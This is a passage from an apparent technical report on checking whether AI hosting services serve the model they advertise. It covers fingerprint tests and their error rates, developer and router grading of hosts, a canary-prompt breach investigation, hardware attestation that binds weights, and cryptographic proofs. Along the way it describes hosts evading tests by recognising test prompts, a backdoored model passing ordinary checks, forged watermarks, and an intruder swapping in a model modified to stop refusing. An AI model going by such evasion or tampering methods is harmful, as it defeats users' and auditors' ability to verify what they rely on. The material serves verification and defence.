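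Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, through Google's API, but averaged 36.95% through the three shadow services. On a legal reasoning task, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the shadow services. Some endpoints gave answers about twice as harmful as the official ones, while others gave noticeably less harmful answers. A researcher using these endpoints could have over- or underestimated the official model's risks without having tested it.

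It would be natural to put the MedQA collapse down to a fake model. But LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money, though they could not confirm it. They therefore keep two findings separate:

- **Divergent behaviour** is any measurable difference from the official API in accuracy, safety, speed or the distribution of answers. It doesn't identify the cause.
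- **Evidence of substitution** requires a fingerprint that matches a specific other model. Even this supports the conclusion without proving it, and it says nothing about the seller's intent.

LLMmap matched the GPT-5 endpoints at two services to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. But those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and a model that small could hardly have done so well. The services may have mixed models, or LLMmap may have been wrong. In two other mismatches, LLMmap identified a more expensive model than the one named (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), and a service trying to cut costs would be unlikely to make that switch. I read the 45.83% as the share of endpoints that need an explanation, and I think the share with substituted models is probably lower.

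Passing the checks also proved little. At one service, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its fingerprint and passed Model Equality Testing on the AIME questions, but its accuracy on them was 40 percentage points below the official API's. Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between what a service charged and how much accuracy it lost, though with so few data points they could have missed a modest one.

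### What a failed test means

To find out how often their checks go wrong, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own. Three served the named model, and three secretly served another:

| Check | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

LLMmap's figures look excellent, and it is tempting to conclude that a host that fails is 95% or 97% likely to be cheating. As with screening a hub for a model's descendants, the actual probability also depends on how common the thing is that the test looks for. If $b$ is the share of hosts that cheat, then

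$$P(\text{substitution} \mid \text{failed test}) = \frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.03\,(1-b)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 hosts cheat, the test catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 27 of the 900 honest hosts, so about 78% of the failures are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 cheat, the test catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 30 honest hosts, so only about 24% of the failures are real. A published list of failures would then name mostly honest companies.

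Nobody knows what share of resellers' endpoints substitute one model for another. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found at least one sign of substitution at 10 of 171 resellers' endpoints, and at 2 of 149 under a stricter rule that required repeated signs. BazaarLink is a vendor, and its figures count flagged endpoints, not confirmed cases. If the true share matched the first figure, a failed LLMmap test would indicate substitution 66% of the time. If it matched the stricter one, the test would do so 30% of the time.

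A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If one host in a hundred cheats, a second failure raises the probability that the host is cheating from 24% to 91%. But many false alarms have a lasting cause, like the missing space at Hugging Face, and will recur every time. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that system prompts added by a host can distort its answers enough to cause false alarms in text-based tests. Before publishing an accusation, a tester should repeat the check with a different method and ask the host for an explanation.

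### Hosts that recognise the test

All these error rates hold only if the host treats the tester like any other customer. A host that recognises a test can send the test requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Hosts can recognise published benchmark questions and fixed fingerprint prompts more easily than ordinary-looking prompts, such as those in the rank-based test.

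*Trust from afar*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, studied this kind of testing with GPT-2, a small early language model. A responder that switched models could pass a test made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed several kinds of prompt exposed the switch. A model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary set of prompts but failed on one query designed with such triggers in mind. The choice of prompts mattered more than the kind of modification. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof.

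A standing body could make switching much riskier than a lone customer can. It could keep its prompts secret, write new ones for each round, send them through ordinary accounts, and test at unpredictable times. It could also afford to keep references for many models up to date. Repetition would let it use quite weak tests. Suppose each monthly test catches a cheating host 30% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 3% of the time, independently of earlier rounds. If the body acts only after three failures in a year, it catches about 75% of cheating hosts and wrongly accuses about 0.5% of honest ones. The host in the earlier example, which saved \$200,000 a year by cheating, would lose money by cheating if its yearly chance of discovery were above 20%.

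Zhang, Jiang and colleagues likewise advise researchers to repeat short checks daily or every few thousand requests, since a service can change models after passing one. Outsiders can't check a result while the prompts are secret, though, so the body could publish each set of prompts and replies once it has stopped using them.

### A secret mark in the reasoning summary

An auditor can get a stronger signal if the host cooperates beforehand. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. It uses the short reasoning summaries that many models now show alongside an answer.

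During set-up, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. It then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The host runs the add-on but never learns the key or the list. Later the auditor needs only the published summary and the model's claimed name. It counts the chosen tokens, $C$, and compares the count with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for genuine summaries of that length:

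$$Z = \frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If genuine summaries contain 100 chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7, a summary with 60 scores −5.7 and fails.

In tests with four small models, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine summaries, the scheme detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. Answer quality barely changed. The scheme detected 8-bit versions more than 90% of the time for three of the models, but between 4% and 45% of the time for the smallest one.

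When the summaries were rewritten with many of their words replaced, detection fell to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. Forgery is a more serious problem, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a substitute on genuine marked summaries and it passed the check up to 63% of the time. The scheme also needs a protected way for the host to use the add-on without copying it, which they assume but do not build.

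Even a perfect mark would authenticate only the summary. A host could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer, unless something else links the two.

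## Using the checks that developers and marketplaces run on hosts

Few customers will run a statistical test on their host, but some developers of open-weight models and some routers already test hosts and publish enough for customers to consider the results.

### Why developers began grading hosts

After Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking in late 2025, users kept reporting benchmark scores that looked wrong. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings. The company responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed top-p, a setting that rules out the least likely tokens, on its own API whenever the model reasons before answering. It then noticed a large gap between its own API's score on one benchmark and a third party's. It tested other hosts and found such gaps were widespread.

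Moonshot worries that users can't tell a weak model from a badly run one, and a user who gets bad answers will probably blame the model.

A host can score badly without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's tool-calling test on Kimi K2 with vLLM. Moonshot's own API had answered the test's 4,000 requests with 1,286 tool calls, none of them malformed. The engineer's first attempt gave "shockingly different results" because of the software, not a swapped model.

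### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot published the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. It consists of six checks:

| Check | What it tests | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the API enforces the required settings | Wrong temperature or top-p |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, for five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
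| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantisation |
| K2VV ToolCall | When and how the model calls tools | Missed, needless or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Repairing real software | Faults that show up in long tasks |

A host has to pass the pre-verification before the benchmarks start. The cache in the fourth check stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Errors in the cache build up over a long answer, and a short benchmark can miss them. Moonshot has released everything except the SWE-Bench check, which needs an isolated environment to run code in.

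Moonshot's own API scores 98.4% on the mathematics check, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The competition has 30 problems, so that makes 960 answers, and the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.984 \times 0.016}{960}} \approx 0.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A host that scores more than about one point lower is probably running something differently. Llama 3 70B lost 0.4 points on a multiple-choice test when stored in 8-bit form, and a loss that small would be indistinguishable from random variation.

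The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host checking its own set-up can afford that. A customer testing over an API needs no chips but has to pay for the replies, which can total up to 94 million tokens for the mathematics check alone.

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models, so they can find faults before customers do, and it works with the makers of vLLM and similar programs to fix the causes. This may do more good than the grades, since most of the faults Moonshot describes are mistakes.

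Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard of hosts' results. In late July 2026 the leaderboard was still a plan, and Moonshot had listed scores only for its own API. No leaderboard seems to have appeared since.

### Grades for named hosts

The verifier's predecessor, the K2 Vendor Verifier, did grade hosts by name. It covers only tool calls, the structured requests a model writes when it wants a program to do something, such as search the web. One measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's API. If Moonshot's API makes $M$ calls, the host makes $N$, and they agree on $B$ of them, the similarity is

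$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{M+N}.$$

If Moonshot's API calls a tool on 1,000 requests and the host calls one on 900, with 800 in common, the similarity is 0.84. The genuine model won't score 1 against itself, because at a temperature of 1.0 the same request sometimes leads to a tool call on one run and not on another. *k2_verifier*, a page in the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope, gives 0.73 as the rough pass mark.

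The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls that have the required format. On 15 November 2025, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Fireworks scored 100% with K2 Thinking, SiliconFlow 98.96% and GMICloud 95.95%. These small differences matter because an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If errors are independent, the chance of making 50 calls without a malformed one is about 59% at SiliconFlow and 13% at GMICloud, although an agent can often retry.

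A host can get a perfect format score and still differ from the developer's API. Fireworks made 1,703 calls, while Moonshot's API made 1,958. Even if Moonshot's API also made all 1,703 of Fireworks's calls, the similarity could be at most 0.93.

SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of the project, lists similarity scores from another round:

| Host | Similarity to Moonshot's API |
|---|---|
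| Novita | 92.87% |
| Groq | 89.39% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% |
| Nebius | 70.49% |
| Chutes | 49.12% |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93% |

A customer building an agent on Kimi K2 would have had good reason to avoid the last two hosts at the time, whatever the cause. Scores this old are weak evidence of how those hosts perform today.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, has also published test results for hosts. Llama Stack's *Test Results Report* (2025) records that Together passed 39 of 76 tests and Fireworks passed 36. The tests checked whether API features worked, so even a perfect score would not have identified the model.

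The third-party company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In the results Willison reproduces, six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%. Most of the top group seemed to be running the latest vLLM. CompactifAI sells highly compressed models that it says keep the original's accuracy. If it served one of those here, the benchmark exposed a change that matters to customers, but only because the score dropped far more than ordinary quantisation would cause.

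### How far to trust a developer's grades

Moonshot sells access to its models in competition with the hosts it grades, and it mixes the two roles. Its announcement of the K2 Thinking results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, also promotes Moonshot's own API as better at tool calls, citing an outside test by Andon Labs.

The auditors in Gujarat were too lenient because the polluters paid them. Moonshot has the opposite incentive, since a bad grade for a host may bring Moonshot customers. A good grade from Moonshot is therefore easier to believe than a bad one. A host that disputes its grade can limit this bias by running the public tests itself and publishing the results.

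Hosts can prepare for public tests. EvalScope even distributes the K2 Thinking requests with Moonshot's own decisions on each.

Even if a host passes without cheating, the result is weak evidence of the model's identity, as with other benchmarks. Tool-call similarity comes closest to an identity test because it compares individual decisions, but the pass mark of 0.73 is low enough that a different model that makes sensible choices could reach it.

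### What a router discloses and tests

*OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) reports that OpenRouter has grown to more than 600 models from over 80 hosts. Price and speed can depend heavily on the host. OpenRouter advertises one DeepSeek model from 16 hosts, with prices that vary about fourfold and speeds from 4 to 57 tokens per second.

For each host, OpenRouter has published the country, the amount of traffic, and whether the host trains on prompts or keeps them. Customers can choose which hosts to allow or exclude for a request. They can also filter by precision, from 4 to 32 bits, but OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* includes "unknown" among the labels. Hosts supply these labels, so customers have to trust the host unless someone measures the precision.

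According to that documentation, OpenRouter favours cheaper hosts by default, so a host can win more traffic by secretly shrinking its model and charging less. Developers can remove some of this risk in a few minutes by setting a minimum precision and naming the hosts they permit.

OpenRouter tests how well hosts perform. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) acknowledged that the same weights at the same precision should give the same results, but that hosts differ in practice. OpenRouter therefore selected a group of hosts that were better at tool calls. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that benchmark scores were 10 to 20% higher with this group than with default routing. Since March 2026, an automatic version has re-evaluated hosts about every five minutes and reordered them for any request that involves tools. *Auto Exacto* lists the criteria as speed, the success rate of tool calls, and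 OpenRouter's own benchmarks.

None of these measures shows which weights a host is running. A smaller model is usually faster, so a host that substituted one could score better on speed, and would score worse only on benchmarks hard enough to reveal the difference.

### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three hosts after an investigation by the security company Dragos. The investigation was about confidentiality, not model identity, but the removals show that a router can drop a host that breaks its promises.

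*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canaries, fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and found three breached providers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each prompt contained its own web link and credentials, including working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. Any attempt to use a key meant that somebody had read the prompt, and Dragos could trace the key to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

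In the largest breach, attackers stole every request Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows in late October. They tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean the host doesn't store the prompt. None of the three hosts knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

Other leaks needed no break-in. Sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, recorded customers' prompts and tried the passwords they found in them. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The developer MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had automatically opened links from some forwarded requests (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). It said it had disabled the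 mechanism on the routes it had confirmed.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 request routes, and several hundred of them passed through a system it couldn't identify. One router was quietly forwarding some traffic to the marketplace. This is a problem for identity as well as privacy, because a customer can't judge a host without knowing that it is involved.

Three days after Dragos's report, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It had notified customers who might be affected, was adapting Dragos's method for continuous use, and was checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

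OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by 1 December. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) identifies them as "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed hosts are the three that attackers breached.

A host can lose most of its traffic when a marketplace removes it. According to Miller, most of Phala's requests came through OpenRouter, which had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day. After 11 November, OpenRouter sent it none. Phala's selling point was hardware that protects prompts even from the host, but it had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

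### The five tests applied to developers and routers

| Test | Developer that grades hosts | Router |
|---|---|---|
| It can check | Yes, it has the genuine weights | Partly, since it can test every host but needs a reference |
| Its name is on the claim | Yes for a dated score, but not for which weights a host serves | It publishes labels and rankings, with no guarantee of the weights |
| It loses by being wrong | It loses little by grading a competitor too harshly | Its customers can leave for another router or go directly to a host |
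| It is independent | No, it competes with the hosts | No, it earns money from their sales |
| It corrects errors in public | Outsiders can repeat most of the tests | It announced the removals but not the names |

Cheap hosts can both hurt and help a router's revenue. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that OpenRouter takes roughly 5% of what customers spend, which is 5 cents on a million tokens that cost \$1. If the customer moves to a host that charges a quarter as much, OpenRouter earns 1.25 cents and needs four times the volume to make up the difference. But low prices and a wide choice of hosts also attract customers to a router, and strict checks would put both at risk.

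A router loses little by removing a small host. Miller puts OpenRouter's total at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so Phala carried at most 0.3% of it, and many of its customers could switch to another host on OpenRouter. Removing a host with a tenth of the traffic would be much harder. Together, a well-known host, has also disclosed a leak of prompts from June and July, yet it isn't on Miller's list of removed hosts. There may be good reasons to treat the cases differently, but OpenRouter's announcement gives no criteria for removal.

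Rašić concludes that customers have to vouch for hosts themselves and send requests only to those hosts. That is sensible for confidential work, but few customers can check a host's weights any better than they can check its privacy promises.

OpenRouter could do much more of this checking. It would need many tests before it could fairly remove a host for substituting a model, because substitution leaves only statistical traces, whereas a stolen key is nearly conclusive evidence. OpenRouter is unusually well placed to run these tests because it can send them through the same channel as its customers' requests, so hosts can't identify them by account. It can also send one prompt to all 16 hosts of a DeepSeek model and look for any whose answers differ from the rest. It would still need the developer's own API as a reference, because if most of the hosts had secretly shrunk the model, a host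 running the original would be the one that differed.

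## Asking the host for hardware attestation

Statistical tests and published grades give indirect evidence of what a host is running, based on its replies. Some hosts can offer more direct evidence, because recent processors and GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software and data a machine has loaded. The attestation comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner.

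Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, explains what a TEE adds to an ordinary server. Even the core of the operating system cannot read the TEE's memory, the hardware disables debugging tools, and the TEE can produce signed proof that it is running the expected code. The main purpose is to keep data secret, so that a hospital could send patient records to a host that cannot read them. Secrecy also depends on proof of which code is running, because the code inside the TEE could itself leak the data. A user who wants to know which model is answering can use the same proof, though it often reveals less about the model than one might assume.

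### One request from start to finish

The AI developer Cohere sells a service named Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a small program on the customer's own computer, the proxy, checks a server before sending it any data. With AMD processors, the procedure goes like this:

1. As the server starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the program that runs the model, and the rules for what else may run. These hashes are its measurements. The GPU measures its own firmware and driver.
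2. The protected part of the server creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves its memory.
3. The proxy sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing its measurements, the public key and a response to the nonce. The GPU provides signed evidence too, which shows whether debugging is off and its secure mode is on.
5. The proxy checks the processor's signature against AMD's certificates. For the GPU it turns to NVIDIA's checking service, which compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and signs the result.
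6. The proxy compares the measurements with the reference values for the approved version of the software, which it takes from a signed release. If anything differs, it refuses to connect.
7. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the server's public key. The server decrypts it inside the TEE, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

The measurements build up in a way that software can't undo. The processor keeps a running value $m$, and for each new component with hash $h$ it calculates

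$$m_{new} = H(m_{old}, h).$$

The toy hash used earlier for signed files can illustrate this. It multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new one and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the firmware's hash is 412, the kernel's is 87 and the server program's is 655. The running value starts at 412. The kernel changes it to 859, because 412 × 31 + 87 = 12,859, and the program changes it to 284. If someone modifies the kernel so that its hash is 88, the final value is 315, and the proxy refuses to connect. With a real hash function, the modified kernel has no practical way to restore the expected value, because software can hash new values into the running value but can't set it directly.

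The nonce stops a host from saving a good report, changing the software and presenting the old report to new customers. The public key in the report stops a host from passing every nonce to one server that runs the claimed model while answering prompts from an ordinary machine with a smaller model. The proxy encrypts each prompt with that key, so only the server that produced the report can read it.

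On servers with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that expires after a few minutes. The proxy then checks the token, not the evidence itself. The customer therefore depends on Intel's service as well as its chips. Intel offers some reassurance by letting customers check that the service ran unmodified code inside Intel's TEEs.

### Why the weights escape the measurement

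A server can pass every check without showing the customer which model it is running. The checks establish that genuine chips in a secure mode have loaded the approved software, but a server usually reads the weights from disk after it has started, when the processor has finished measuring. In the toy example, the final value is 284 whether the program then loads Kimi K3 or a model a hundredth of its size. The GPU's evidence doesn't identify the model either, because it covers the chip's firmware, driver and security settings, not the weights in its memory.

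A valid GPU attestation identifies the model only if the measurements cover a hash of the weights and the measured software refuses to load any others. The host can change an unmeasured hash without anyone noticing, and even a measured hash doesn't show which weights were loaded unless the software enforces it.

Other files can go unmeasured in the same way. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurements. A malicious insider could have used those files to make the system run other code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. This was one of 28 issues found in the audit, eight of them severe.

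A host may also fail to notice that its own model has changed. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) describes how an intruder replaced the model behind one of the company's endpoints for about 53 hours with a copy modified to stop refusing requests. Refusals on one set of harmful prompts fell from 98 in 100 to 1 in 100, but scores on two capability benchmarks didn't change, so a benchmark check would have missed the swap. An attestation that covered the weights should have revealed it to any customer whose software checked the attestation when connecting.

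### How Tinfoil binds the weights

Tinfoil (2026), a host that runs open-weight models in TEEs, built a tool called Modelwrap to close this gap. The tool downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's hashes and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then builds a Merkle tree over the image, the same structure used in Certificate Transparency to prove what a log contains.

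The image consists of blocks of 4 KB, and the tool hashes each one. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 of them. The tool packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single root hash remains. A model of 140 GB has about 34 million blocks and needs four layers of hashes above them. The hashes add little to the size of the image:

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \frac{1}{128^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%.$$

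The root hash then has to be included in the measurements. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, it goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. In the toy example, this adds a fourth component. A hash of 503 for that component changes the final value from 284 to 307, and a hash of 504 changes it to 308. The final value is therefore tied to one set of weights before the processor reads any of them.

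A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity enforces the commitment. Whenever the server program reads a block of weights from disk, dm-verity hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the committed value. If a single bit differs, the program gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have used this mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. Tinfoil can use the ordinary version of vLLM because the server program needs no changes.

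Anyone can download the same version of the model, run Modelwrap and see whether the root hash matches the attested one. Tinfoil also provides a program that requests the report, verifies the chain of signatures and fetches the reference value through Sigstore. This check shows that the server's files contain the same bytes as the published model, which is the strictest of the four meanings of "the same model". An 8-bit copy, which the statistical tests had little power to detect, would fail as soon as the server read the first altered block.

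Tinfoil considered simpler designs. Putting the weights in the main system image, which the processor already measures, would have required a separate image for each model. Checking a developer's signature after downloading wasn't enough, because the software that manages the virtual machine could alter the disk afterwards. dm-verity checks the data every time the server reads it from the disk.

The disk check doesn't cover what the program does with the weights once they are in memory. vLLM can load 16-bit weights and convert them to 8 bits, and every block would still pass the check. Miller mentions that SGLang, a similar program, has a function for updating a model's weights. The program could also pass the decrypted prompt to a cheaper model on another server. Outsiders can rule these things out only if the measurements cover the program and its start-up options, and somebody has read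 both. If the measured settings also fix the temperature and any system prompt, the customer has good evidence that the host performs the same computation as well as holding the right files.

### What attestation costs

Most of Modelwrap's own overhead comes before the server starts answering requests. Packing the 554 GB Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but each version has to be packed only once. Reading weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with verification. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity has nothing left to check, so the model runs at full speed.

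Running a model inside a TEE slows its replies. On one H100 chip with a model of 8 billion weights, Cai and colleagues report 2.88% less throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.38% less with one. A host would therefore need about 3% more chips to serve the same traffic when busy, and about 18% more if it handled one request at a time. Commercial hosts batch requests whenever they can, so their actual overhead is probably closer to the lower figure.

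That seems a small overhead for evidence much stronger than any test of replies can give. But a model the size of Kimi K3 needs many chips working together, and a measurement on a single chip doesn't include the overhead of protecting the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those connections outside the scope of their design. Customers also can't set up attestation themselves, because the host has to own suitable hardware and agree to use it. A host that saves money by secretly shrinking its models has a strong incentive to refuse.

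### What different providers let outsiders check

Few of the services that run models in TEEs set out to prove which model they run:

| Provider | Stage | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | In service | The software and, for open-weight models, the exact weights |
| Cohere | In service | The software; the weights only if that software accepts no others |
| NEAR AI | In service | The software and settings, which are public; the weights only if these fix their hash |
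| Phala | In service | The software, if the server has its protection switched on; the weights only if that software fixes their hash |
| Anthropic | Design paper | The workload, if the developer chooses to allow it |
| OpenAI | Testing | Too early to say |
| Google Cloud | Rents out protected machines | Whatever the customer who builds a service on them decides to measure |

Cohere's list of what it measures includes the firmware, kernel, model-running program, container policy and GPU software, but not the weights. Cohere publishes the source code and builds it reproducibly, so a determined customer could find out whether the program accepts only one set of weights. For everyone else, the service protects prompts and shows that Cohere's approved software received them.

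Phala also passes requests to other attested hosts, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI, which adds a layer to verify. In *Private Inference*, Phala promises an attestation report for its gateway, a signed receipt for the response, and a reference to the attested session at the host that served it. The customer needs all three because an attestation of the gateway alone doesn't cover the server that produced the answer.

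Anthropic's design paper treats protecting the user's data and protecting the model's weights as independent goals, and a system can pursue either or both. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret must be able to confirm what software will receive them. Letting users confirm what software receives their prompts is optional. Without that option, the prompts can still be confidential, but users have to take the developer's word for it. These priorities make sense for a company mainly worried about the theft of its weights, but they do little for a customer who doubts that the model is the one advertised.

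According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which runs the model inside a TEE that the client can check. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out protected machines that others can use to build such services. The market is still small, and Miller reports that hosts using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic.

If Anthropic or OpenAI published attested hashes of their weights, customers couldn't verify them independently, because outsiders don't have the files. They could only check whether a hash had changed. Tinfoil offers this check for private models, whose owners can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested server. The check would still be quite useful for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because it would expose silent updates to the weights. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same attested hash, customers would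 also no longer need to take Anthropic's word that the two models share weights.

### Two failures in November 2026

Phala, apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed in November, offers inference only in TEEs, but the breached server was in developer mode, which bypassed the protection. According to Miller, who links to the company's incident report, the intruder also got through a system that the TEE didn't protect. Miller thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped the attack.

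An outside developer had already reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a debugging mode. By May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker that re-checks hosts' attestations daily, had failed Phala's service for having debugging paths. In a separate incident in June, an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud API to change protected machines belonging to other customers. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says that the company fixed the bug and undid the changes. Attestation is meant to expose such tampering, but it can do so only for customers whose software checks the measurements and refuses servers in a debugging mode.

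NEAR AI's failure was different because the protection was switched on. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, attributes the failure to a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran models inside the protected area. An intruder used the flaw to run code on one server and, on 8 November, could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

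From there the intruder reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from its discontinued chat service. NEAR AI replaced the affected credentials, installed a fix on all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers.

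NEAR AI acknowledges that a TEE keeps out the operator and the host but can't protect against a flaw in the software inside it. The server had presumably loaded exactly the software NEAR AI had published, so its measurements would have matched throughout. The tracker had even rated NEAR AI higher than Phala. An intruder who can run code inside the server might also swap the model or edit its replies, and measurements taken at start-up wouldn't show the change.

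The attestation still has some value. The software and its settings were public, so outsiders could look for flaws before and after the attack, and volunteers had been doing so. But publishing code only helps if someone competent reads it. NEAR AI says it now scrutinizes the software that runs the model as closely as the TEE itself.

### The chip maker as intermediary

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are in a strong position to vouch that a machine loaded particular software. They build the signing keys into the chips, so a host can't produce a valid report with software alone. Each report covers one specific machine at one time. The makers earn their money from chips that hosts end up using, but they would gain very little by helping one host lie, and a proven lie could damage an entire product line. Reports also include the chip's patch level, so a client can refuse a machine that lacks an important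 fix.

It is less clear what customers could do if a chip maker failed them. Only a few companies make these chips, and a host can't replace its processors quickly. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar but kept trusting Comodo after a similar attack, and a large chip maker would probably be even harder to drop than Comodo. Physical attacks can also defeat the protection, such as the one described in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to withstand.

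Even a perfect chip can't tell whether the code it loaded has a flaw, or whether the weights deserve the name Kimi K3. To get from a signed report to a model's name, the customer has to rely on several parties:

| Claim | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|
| These files are the developer's model | The developer, by signing them |
| These files have this root hash | Anyone who repeats the calculation |
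| This software accepts only weights with that root hash | Someone who has read the code and rebuilt it |
| This machine loaded this software | The chip makers |

For an open-weight model, outsiders can check the second and third claims without the host's cooperation if the software is public. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone it gives access to the weights can calculate the root hash.

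Many customers won't check these claims themselves. Cohere's app displays a badge with the current attestation status of each encrypted deployment, but customers who rely on it are trusting Cohere to report honestly on its own service. The proxy on the customer's computer gives better evidence because it runs the checks itself, and it doesn't send the prompt if a check fails.

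## Asking the host for a cryptographic proof or a recomputation

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker. A cryptographic proof removes that need. The host produces mathematical evidence that a particular set of weights gave a particular answer, and the customer checks it on an ordinary computer, whatever hardware the host used. Such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models, so a host would probably prove only a sample of its answers. Someone who holds the weights can also recompute the answers, which takes much less computation.

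### Proving an answer without showing the weights

The host begins with a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. A simple commitment is a hash of the weights together with a long random number. The host has no practical way to find different weights that give the same hash, and outsiders can't use the hash to test guesses about the weights because they don't know the random number.

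For each answer, the host then proves that it knows weights $\theta$ and a random number $s$ such that

$$C(\theta, s) = c \quad \text{and} \quad M_\theta(x) = y,$$

where $c$ is the published commitment, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $C$ the function that makes the commitment and $M_\theta$ the model's calculation.

The proof must be sound and zero-knowledge. Soundness means that a host has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes if its committed weights did not give the answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines zero knowledge to mean that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. Developers of closed models need zero knowledge because they keep their weights secret.

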